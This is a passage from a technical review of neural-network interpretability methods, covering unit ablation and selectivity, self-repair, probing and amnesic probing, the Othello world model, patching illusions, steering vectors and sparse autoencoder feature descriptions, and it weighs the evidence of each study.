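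Suppose the imaginary clock detector has a mean activation of 8 for wall clocks, 6 for dinner plates, 4 for bicycles, and 1 each for trees and dogs. The other four classes average 3, so its selectivity is (8 − 3) ÷ (8 + 3), or about 0.45. If there are instead 500 classes and the unit averages 1 for everything except clocks, plates and bicycles, its selectivity rises to 0.77. A unit that responded at 8 to clocks and at 1 to everything else would score 0.78, so the index barely distinguishes an arc detector from a real clock detector. A high score shows that a unit responds more strongly to a class than to the average of the others, but not that it responds more strongly to that class than to the things most easily confused with it.

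### Damage to overall performance

Morcos and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet. They set one unit's activity to zero at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images grew. If class-selective units mattered more, selectivity would correlate positively with this increase in error. The rank correlation was 0.095 for MNIST and −0.428 for CIFAR-10. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and that studying selective units, or the inputs that excite them most, may be misleading.

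The CIFAR-10 correlation across all layers partly reflects depth, because selectivity rose with depth in these networks while removing units did more damage in early layers. When the researchers analysed each layer separately, the negative relationship between selectivity and damage came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. These results are good evidence that selectivity doesn't predict overall damage, but weak evidence that selective units are harmful.

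### Damage class by class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but recorded the loss of accuracy for each class. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 types of scene responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Such losses are hard to detect from overall accuracy because, if the classes are equally common, a loss of 23 points on one of them lowers the average by only 23 ÷ 365, or 0.06 points.

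Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it reduces overall accuracy, but they found that it predicts the largest drop on any single class reasonably well. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. A unit can matter to the network by supporting accuracy in general or by supporting accuracy on its preferred class. These are different traits, so a selectivity index need not correlate with a measure of general usefulness.

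The largest drop tends to overstate the effect of removing a unit, though, because the biggest of 365 noisy differences will usually look substantial. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by removing random directions from the same layer. This produced smaller largest drops than removing units did, so noise alone does not explain the effect of removing units. The researchers also trained a simple classifier that used a unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class its removal would damage most. It was right for 38% of units in two networks it was not trained on, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. The two methods therefore converge, but the prediction was still wrong for most units.

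Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, ran a better discriminant test. They trained an AlexNet without class labels, found groups of units selective for faces, scenes, bodies and words, and set each group to zero in turn. Removing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 percentage points on the ten ImageNet classes it affected most. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same classes by 2.4 points. The researchers picked the ten classes using one set of images and measured the change in accuracy on another, so that chance variation in the first set would not exaggerate the effect.

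The experiment by Prince and colleagues comes close to Campbell and Fiske's design, with several traits and two methods (activation and ablation). Classes that activated a group of units more strongly tended to lose more accuracy when the group was removed, with an average correlation of 0.57. For random groups of the same size, the correlation was near zero. These results support the separation between groups better than they support the name "face units", because ImageNet has no face class and the classes that lost the most accuracy without these units included several breeds of dog.

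### Objects within scenes

A unit can also serve a class without being selective for it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a VGG-16 network that classifies scenes. They used training images to rank the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much each one's removal harmed the recognition of ski resorts. Then they removed whole groups and tested the network on new images:

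| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | no figure |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units are indispensable on the ski-resort measure but hardly matter on the right-hand measure, while the reverse is true of the other 492.

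The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues named each unit by comparing the image areas where it was most active with objects outlined by a separate model. None of the four is a ski-resort detector, and a snow unit that also fires for other winter scenes would get only a moderate class-selectivity score. Across the layer, units that mattered to many classes matched object names better than those that mattered to one class or none. Morcos and colleagues had warned that their results might not apply to units selective for features instead of classes, and these findings are a good reason to take that warning seriously.

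In the classifier, Bau and colleagues chose units by how much damage removing them caused, and read their labels afterwards. In a generator, a network that produces pictures, they started from the labels instead. The pictures were of churches, and they set to zero the 20 units whose activity best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 images, while buildings stayed in place and even appeared where trees had hidden them. This is a stronger test of the labels because the result could have contradicted them. The intact buildings are discriminant evidence. Almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees.

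Bau and colleagues also switched on 20 units associated with doors. New doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in trees or in the sky. Whether the units produce a door therefore depends on the rest of the picture.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can only show what happens when a network loses a unit that it was trained with. It cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing what the network was trained to minimize:

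total loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

Training penalizes selective units when α is negative and rewards them when α is positive. In a ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, a penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by roughly 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. The ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at an extreme setting.

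Selectivity might have shifted from individual units to combinations of units, which the penalty did not cover. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations they could find, and these became less selective too.

Their experiment is strong evidence that good classifiers don't need very selective units. It provides little evidence about whether an ordinary network uses its selective units, because a network trained under a penalty can learn a different solution. A selective unit could also help the network learn early in training and become less necessary later. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) concluded that class selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data.

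### Selective units and brain responses

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, measured a different outcome, which was how well network activations predict responses in the human brain. They identified face-, body- and scene-selective units in 35 networks and predicted responses in brain regions with the same preferences. Leaving out the selective units barely affected the predictions, and using only the selective units made them substantially worse.

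Hu and colleagues cite Dipani and Ratan Murty's paper as evidence that selectivity poorly predicts task importance. But Dipani and Ratan Murty did not measure the networks' task performance. They left the networks intact and only withheld some units from the model that predicted brain activity, so their result does not conflict with the damage that Prince and colleagues found.

Their study does raise a problem of reliability, because selecting units with two standard sets of test images gave very different groups in the same networks. Prince and colleagues had found that the units they selected kept their preferences on a second set of images. The two findings are compatible, since a group can keep its average preference on a second set even if that set would have selected other units. Any claim about "the face units" therefore depends on the images used to find them.

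For language models, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that among ten sparse autoencoder features selective for people's names, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects when ablated (r = −0.56). With only ten features, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.88 to 0.11, so there may be no true correlation.

### What to put in the unit's place

Morcos, Zhou, Bau, Prince and their colleagues all removed units by setting them to zero, so their results share any errors this method introduces. Morcos and colleagues also tried replacing activity with its mean, which did more damage than zero in CIFAR-10 networks, probably because units in these networks often output zero. A unit that outputs 0 for nine images and 10 for a tenth has a mean of 1, a value it never outputs.

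For language models, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that setting activations to zero can push them far outside their usual range, and prefers replacing them with their mean or with an activation from another input. These replacements remove only the information that varies across the inputs they come from. If a researcher computed the clock detector's mean over photographs of clocks, the replacement would leave most of the clock signal in place. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* points out that when researchers compute a separate mean for each position in a prompt, only the longest prompt contributes to the mean at the last position. That mean is the prompt's own activation, so replacing the activation with it changes nothing.

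Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these choices on one scale. They gave language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and m is the midpoint between the two, replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

λ = (v − m) ÷ (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the opposite statement.

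Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m is 4. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which replaces the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" twice as strong as normal. On the false statement, setting it to zero is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal it was supposed to remove. A researcher could conclude that the neuron matters only for true statements, although it carries the same information about both.

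### When other components compensate

Even a well-chosen replacement can give a misleading result if the rest of the network makes up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this with single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the score for the correct next word with the change in the head's direct effect, meaning what its output adds to that score without passing through later components:

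self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the ablation would credit the head with less than half of its direct contribution.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

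Some of the compensation happens without a backup component. Before a language model computes its scores, a normalization step divides the final activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces this size, so the step amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes normalization amplify the rest by 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair. In one small model, where only normalization could compensate, setting a helpful head to zero sometimes raised the correct word's score, which would make the head look harmful.

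They doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, and that "repair" is the wrong word. On their account, some neurons push against an earlier neuron's signal all the time. When a researcher removes the signal, the opposition disappears with it, and this looks like compensation. They predicted that a later neuron's contribution to the answer would follow a straight line:

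contribution = baseline + γλ

If γ is negative, the neuron opposes the signal in the intact model. A backup that switched on only after damage would instead stay flat and then rise. Of 81 directions tested in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the effect of intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range.

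This is good evidence against a hidden switch in the cases Ahmad and colleagues tested. But they chose directions linked to words for truth and falsity, and the lines describe averages over many prompts for one narrow task. Rushing and Nanda found noise at the level of individual words in ordinary text, which could occur even if the average response is steady. The two papers also differ on normalization, though they cover different components. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

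The evidence for self-repair comes from language models. In image classifiers, plain redundancy between units can also hide their role, and removing them together, as Bau and colleagues did with their groups of 20, can reveal it. To test for self-repair, a researcher can ablate a component while holding all later ones at their original activity. If the damage appears only then, the later components had been compensating for its loss. But this also stops later components from responding normally to the ablated one's output, so the test measures only the component's direct contribution.

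## Properties that probes can read, and what happens when they are removed or changed

The ablation studies described so far removed units or components. A property such as a word's part of speech can be spread over hundreds of units, so researchers often start with a probe instead. But a network need not use what a probe can read, as in the case of Huang and Chang's image model. We first consider what we can infer from a probe's accuracy, and then how often networks don't use what probes can read.

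### What a high probe accuracy means

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from its own learning. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model from 2018. Given ELMo's activations for a word, the probe had to choose among 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo's training gave it no information about these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

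selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. Because the flexible probe could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, its high accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity also changed which layer looked better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

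The control task is a discriminant test, because it applies the same method to a trait that ELMo should not represent. But it mostly measures how easily a probe can memorize words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas its random tag never changes, so the best strategy for the control task is to memorize each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe would rank as the least selective of those compared, although another test in the paper indicated the opposite.

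A control can be more informative if it targets a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching in earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

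### Readable properties that the task never needed

A selective probe can still read a property that is not useful for the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created training sets in which a chosen property could not help. Their models classified pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For one training set, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They trained a model on these pairs, then tried to read tense from its activations for new sentences.

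A probe identified the tense correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 82.9% on a comparison model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Results were similar when probing whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input. Both models started with embeddings already trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance.

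They also trained networks on strings of letters in which only the first letter mattered, after inserting a "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks, so a network with spare capacity may retain information that it doesn't need for its task.

These experiments show that training on a task is not what makes tense readable. Ravichander and colleagues did not remove tense from the activations and check whether the answers changed, so the models may still have used it.

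### Removing what the probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did remove properties from activations, using BERT. They trained a linear classifier to read a property, and then projected the activations so that this classifier could no longer tell the labels apart. For a single direction w of length 1, the projection is

h ← h − (w·h)w

Every activation then has the value 0 along w. The property may still be readable from other directions, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new classifier on what remained and projected again. They repeated this until a classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always choosing the most common label. They then passed the reduced activations to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

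Removing hundreds of directions will damage almost any network, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. Before any directions were removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because the input in this test included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed, of 768 | Words correct without the property | Words correct without random directions |
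|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The two methods disagree most clearly on phrase boundaries. Probes could read them about 25 points better than always guessing the most common label, yet removing them did no harm. The methods agree on broad parts of speech, where removing the property did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing grammatical relations did the most damage, but it took out 738 of 768 directions, and removing random directions did almost as much. Without that control, grammatical relations would look like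 the most important property.

Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance for predicting words, partly because they used raw accuracy. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy in the table but the smallest advantage over its baseline. Ranking the properties by that advantage instead gives a rank correlation of about 0.77 with the loss of word-prediction accuracy. Six properties are too few to establish a relationship, and removing properties with more labels also removed more directions, but the table is weaker evidence against probing than the original correlation suggests.

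The finding about phrase boundaries also doesn't show that BERT never uses them. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as BERT's training does, removing the starts and ends of phrases lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. Removing them from the middle layers also had some effect. The output layer may not need phrase boundaries because earlier layers have already used them.

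Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original removal method, removing random directions this time did more damage than removing the targeted ones for grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, that would leave no evidence that BERT uses either property.

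They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which is the difference between the average activation for words with that label and the average for all other words. For grammatical relations, it removed 41 directions instead of 779. Word accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions. With the other method, LEACE, accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 93.7% after random removal. Both methods also lowered accuracy more than random removal did for the two part-of-speech properties. These results strengthened the evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations, but reduced the estimated loss in accuracy from 85 points to between 7 and 15. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not get the data to retest phrase boundaries.

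Removing random directions is a fairly weak control, because they may carry little of the information that BERT uses. A stricter control would remove the directions for a different property, much as Li and Subramani removed the circuits for other tasks.

### A game board that researchers can read and edit

Probing and intervention agree much better in a network trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A player therefore has to know the colour of the discs on the board to know which moves are legal.

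In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style language model on 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves. The model saw only the names of squares, never a board or the rules, but its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization cannot explain this, because a model trained without any games from one of the four possible openings did almost as well, at 0.02%.

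Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misread at least 20% of squares. A probe with a hidden layer misread only 1.7% at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained copy of the network. The probe's accuracy therefore depended on what the network had learned, not only on the probe's own ability to work out the board from the list of moves.

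To test whether the model used this board, they chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour, then did the same in each later layer. In one example, the next layer reversed the first edit, much like the self-repair seen in other language models, but it stopped doing so after further edits.

They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Editing reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced them from 2.59 to 0.06.

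This is unusually strong evidence because the rules of Othello determine the correct result independently of the probe. They specify which moves should appear, disappear or stay, so the experiment tests discriminant predictions as well as convergent ones. It had no control with equally large edits in random directions, but general damage to the model would be very unlikely to produce the right set of moves for a board the model had never encountered.

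Later work changed the description of what the model represents. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move. Accuracy was 99.6%, compared with 75% for probes that classified discs as black or white. The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained on a slightly different property. A black disc is "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones, and a linear probe cannot combine the disc's owner with the move number to recover its colour. Editing also became simpler, since adding a multiple of the new probe's direction was enough to reduce errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

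Nanda and colleagues also found a limit to the board explanation. If the model works out legal moves from the board, the board should be complete in an earlier layer than the moves. But from about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct in an earlier layer than the board. This happened even when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that made each move legal. Editing the board late in the game still worked, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the model has several ways of finding legal moves, including shortcuts that work when few squares are empty. The edits show that the board can determine the model's moves, but not that the model always works them out from the board.

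In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and concluded that all seven learned the board's layout, so the finding does not depend on one network.

### When an edit works for the wrong reason

An intervention can also produce the expected behaviour without acting on anything the network normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole component.

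Suppose a component has two activations. The first is 2 for prompt A and −2 for prompt B, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, but it is 0 for both prompts, so it normally has no effect on how they differ:

A = (2, 0)  B = (−2, 0)

A researcher now patches from A into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The value along v is √2 for A and −√2 for B. Patching adds the difference to B:

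(−2, 0) + 2√2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 2)

The second activation has changed from 0 to 2, a value it had on neither prompt, and later layers respond to it. If a positive value there pushes the model towards A's answer, the experiment wrongly appears to have found the direction that represents the difference between the prompts. The direction v combines a part that distinguishes the prompts but has no effect, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected, with a part that produces the effect but doesn't distinguish the prompts, which they call dormant.

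They found such a direction in a language model doing the IOI task of choosing between two names, by searching for directions that change the answer when patched. The direction seemed to encode the names' positions, but it lay in an MLP layer that contributed almost nothing to the task according to an earlier circuit analysis. They argue that most MLP layers between two communicating components will contain directions like this. The same mechanism could explain why researchers can edit a fact in a language model by changing weights that do not seem to store it.

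In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The objection to the definition has some merit. An MLP layer usually has more neurons than its output has dimensions, so almost any direction in it will have a component that doesn't affect later layers, and having one can't be enough to make a direction illusory. A more useful test is to patch only along the component that does affect later layers. In the example, this would change nothing because the second activation is 0 for both prompts. If the model really uses a direction, the effect should remain.

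Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching along directions. In the same IOI task they found another direction for name position, and further experiments on the model's mechanism supported it. They also consider patching safer in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and the Othello edits were made there. Nanda and colleagues had also trained their probes to read the board, not to change the moves, so the effect on the moves was a separate test. When researchers select a direction because patching it changes the answer, that change cannot also count as independent confirmation.

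### Many directions with similar effects

Steering raises a related problem, because several vectors might change behaviour in the same way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is unavoidable. For small changes, adding αv to a layer's activations changes the output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J describes how the scores respond to each activation. If some direction v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

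J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does. Any multiple of v₀ would work too, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. The argument requires v₀ to have no effect on any prompt, although J changes from one prompt to another. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of inactive directions from how little the activations vary along them, and they acknowledge that they did not verify that these are directions with Jv₀ = 0.

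One study steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B towards five traits, including formality and politeness, and then added random directions perpendicular to the steering vector. Classifiers scored the generated text for each trait, and the added directions changed these scores by only 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations on average. For sentiment in Llama, two ways of extracting the steering vector gave directions about 123 degrees apart, but the scores differed by just 0.19 standard deviations.

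Similar trait scores do not mean that the outputs were the same, however. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the scores for the next word by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular direction of the same length moved them by another 40.9, so that direction clearly had an effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one made a larger difference, 57.8. But two unrelated shifts of 43.7 and 40.9 would be expected to end up about √(43.7² + 40.9²) = 59.9 apart, so the larger difference is no evidence that the perpendicular direction was special. The experiments support the more modest conclusion that measuring a trait in the generated text may not be enough to tell one steering direction from another.

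Braun (2025) found a similar result in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Seven types of training prompt produced steering vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

Braun also found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction. Reading a property and changing it therefore converge to some extent, but separation can only partly predict whether steering succeeds. The size of the effect also varied between inputs, which a single measure of separation for a whole behaviour cannot explain. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

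### Two probes for a model's internal language

Two probes can give conflicting results even before anyone intervenes on the model. Some researchers have proposed that multilingual models work internally in English, even when they read one language and write another. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared two ways of testing this on the same activations.

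One kind of probe learns which region of activation space each language usually occupies and assigns a new activation to the most likely language. The other passes an intermediate activation directly to the model's output layer, skipping the remaining layers, and checks the language of the resulting words. The second kind detected considerably more English than the first. Adding a trained adjustment before the output layer shifted the second kind's estimates towards the languages of the task, so even closely related versions of the method gave different results.

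Bayazit and colleagues also followed two models through training and measured how often the two kinds of probe chose the same main language. Agreement stayed low throughout, though each kind of probe gave similar patterns across subjects such as science and the arts. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the measurements were fairly reliable but showed little convergent validity.

Both probes could still be right, because an activation might lie closest to those for Turkish text while the output layer most easily turns it into an English word. "The model works in English" could refer to either property, and Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that there is no known correct answer to check the probes against. They did not test interventions. An experiment could remove what each probe reads and measure the effect on a Turkish answer, using an equally large change unrelated to language as the control.

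## Sparse autoencoder features tested by their inputs, their effects and random baselines

A probe can only find a property that a researcher has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead gives researchers a long list of candidate features to name afterwards, by rewriting activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The layer produces 2,304 activations for each token (a word or part of a word). Each SAE had a dictionary of 73,728 features, and about 160 of them were active for a typical token in the main comparison.

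### From activations to labelled features

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the layer's activations h into m feature activations z, and the decoder uses these to rebuild h:

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m·d_m

The function σ sets most feature activations to zero. In the original design, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activity. Newer architectures limit activity more directly. TopK keeps only the k largest feature activations for each input, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns thresholds that an activation must exceed.

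Each feature therefore has two directions. Its row of W_enc determines which inputs activate it, and its decoder vector d determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers also add d to the model's activations when they steer with the feature. The training objective does not require one description to fit both the inputs that activate a feature and what the feature adds.

Labeling 73,728 features by hand is impractical, so the usual procedure automates exemplar search. A language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a short description. A language model then scores the description in one of several ways. In simulation scoring, it uses the description to predict the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, it uses the description to pick out the texts that activate the feature.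 In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens activated the feature. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that did not, so guessing would be right half the time.

These scores all concern inputs, and they are weak discriminant tests because they use random texts. If a feature responds only to jazz and the description is "music", the score will be close to perfect, because few of the random texts will be about other kinds of music. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* instead uses negative sentences that are similar to the activating ones. These were more effective at refuting descriptions and exposed biases in existing methods.

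### Labels from inputs and labels from effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model more likely to write about war when amplified. They suggest that it promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". A researcher would have called it a business feature after exemplar search alone, or a war feature after steering alone.

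To see how much this matters in general, they made feature descriptions from three kinds of evidence. The first was the usual set of texts that activate the feature. The second was vocabulary projection, which multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into word scores, then lists the highest- and lowest-scoring words. The third was the set of words whose scores changed most when they amplified the feature.

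The researchers tested every description against the feature's inputs and its effects on the model's output. In the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model under study continued prompts such as "I think", then repeated this with two randomly chosen features. A language model judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so a random guess had a one in three chance of being correct.

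The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. "Residual" features come from SAEs trained on the residual stream, and "MLP" features from SAEs trained on MLP layers. The last column covers ordinary neurons.

| Description made from | Gemma 2 2B, residual | Gemma 2 2B, MLP | Llama 3.1 8B, residual | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
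|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Changes after amplification | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three kinds of evidence | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

Descriptions made from activating texts did better on the input test than those from either output method in every column. On the output test they did worst in three columns, but in the fourth, Llama's residual features, they beat vocabulary projection. For Gemma's MLP features, they scored 35.1% on the output test, with a margin of error of 2.1 points, which is not clearly better than guessing.

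Part of this pattern is method variance. A description written from activating texts and the input test both depend on which texts activate the feature, so passing the input test is closer to reliability than to validity on Campbell and Fiske's scale. The output test is a more independent check on such descriptions, and they fail it more often.

The columns are harder to compare with each other. If none of the ten sentences activates a sparse feature, both averages are zero and the description fails. An ordinary neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so even an irrelevant description might pass about half the time. The 85.6% for neurons is therefore no evidence that neurons are easier to describe than SAE features.

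Combining all three kinds of evidence clearly raised both scores in Gemma, but for Llama's neurons the combination did worse on the output test than vocabulary projection alone. A combined description can also pass both tests when the input and output evidence point to different concepts. For example, "Business competition and war" would probably pass the input test because of its first half and the output test because of its second.

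Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared by hand the descriptions of 100 SAE features from activating texts and from vocabulary projection. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the projection gave a more general concept. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so unrelated pairs could be more common among features in general.

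In earlier work, GPT-4 labeled neurons in GPT-2 based on the texts that activated them. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Jing Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that these neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts in their labels.

Output-based descriptions can also help with features that exemplar search cannot label. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma SAEs are "dead", meaning that no text in the dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used vocabulary projection and amplification to build prompts for a sample of these features. The prompts activated 62% of the residual features but only 9% of the MLP features, and most successes came from prompts with a single word after the start marker. They tried around 1,600 prompts for each feature, so the result would be better evidence for the descriptions if the same number of random words activated fewer features.

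### Features that respond to words and features that produce them

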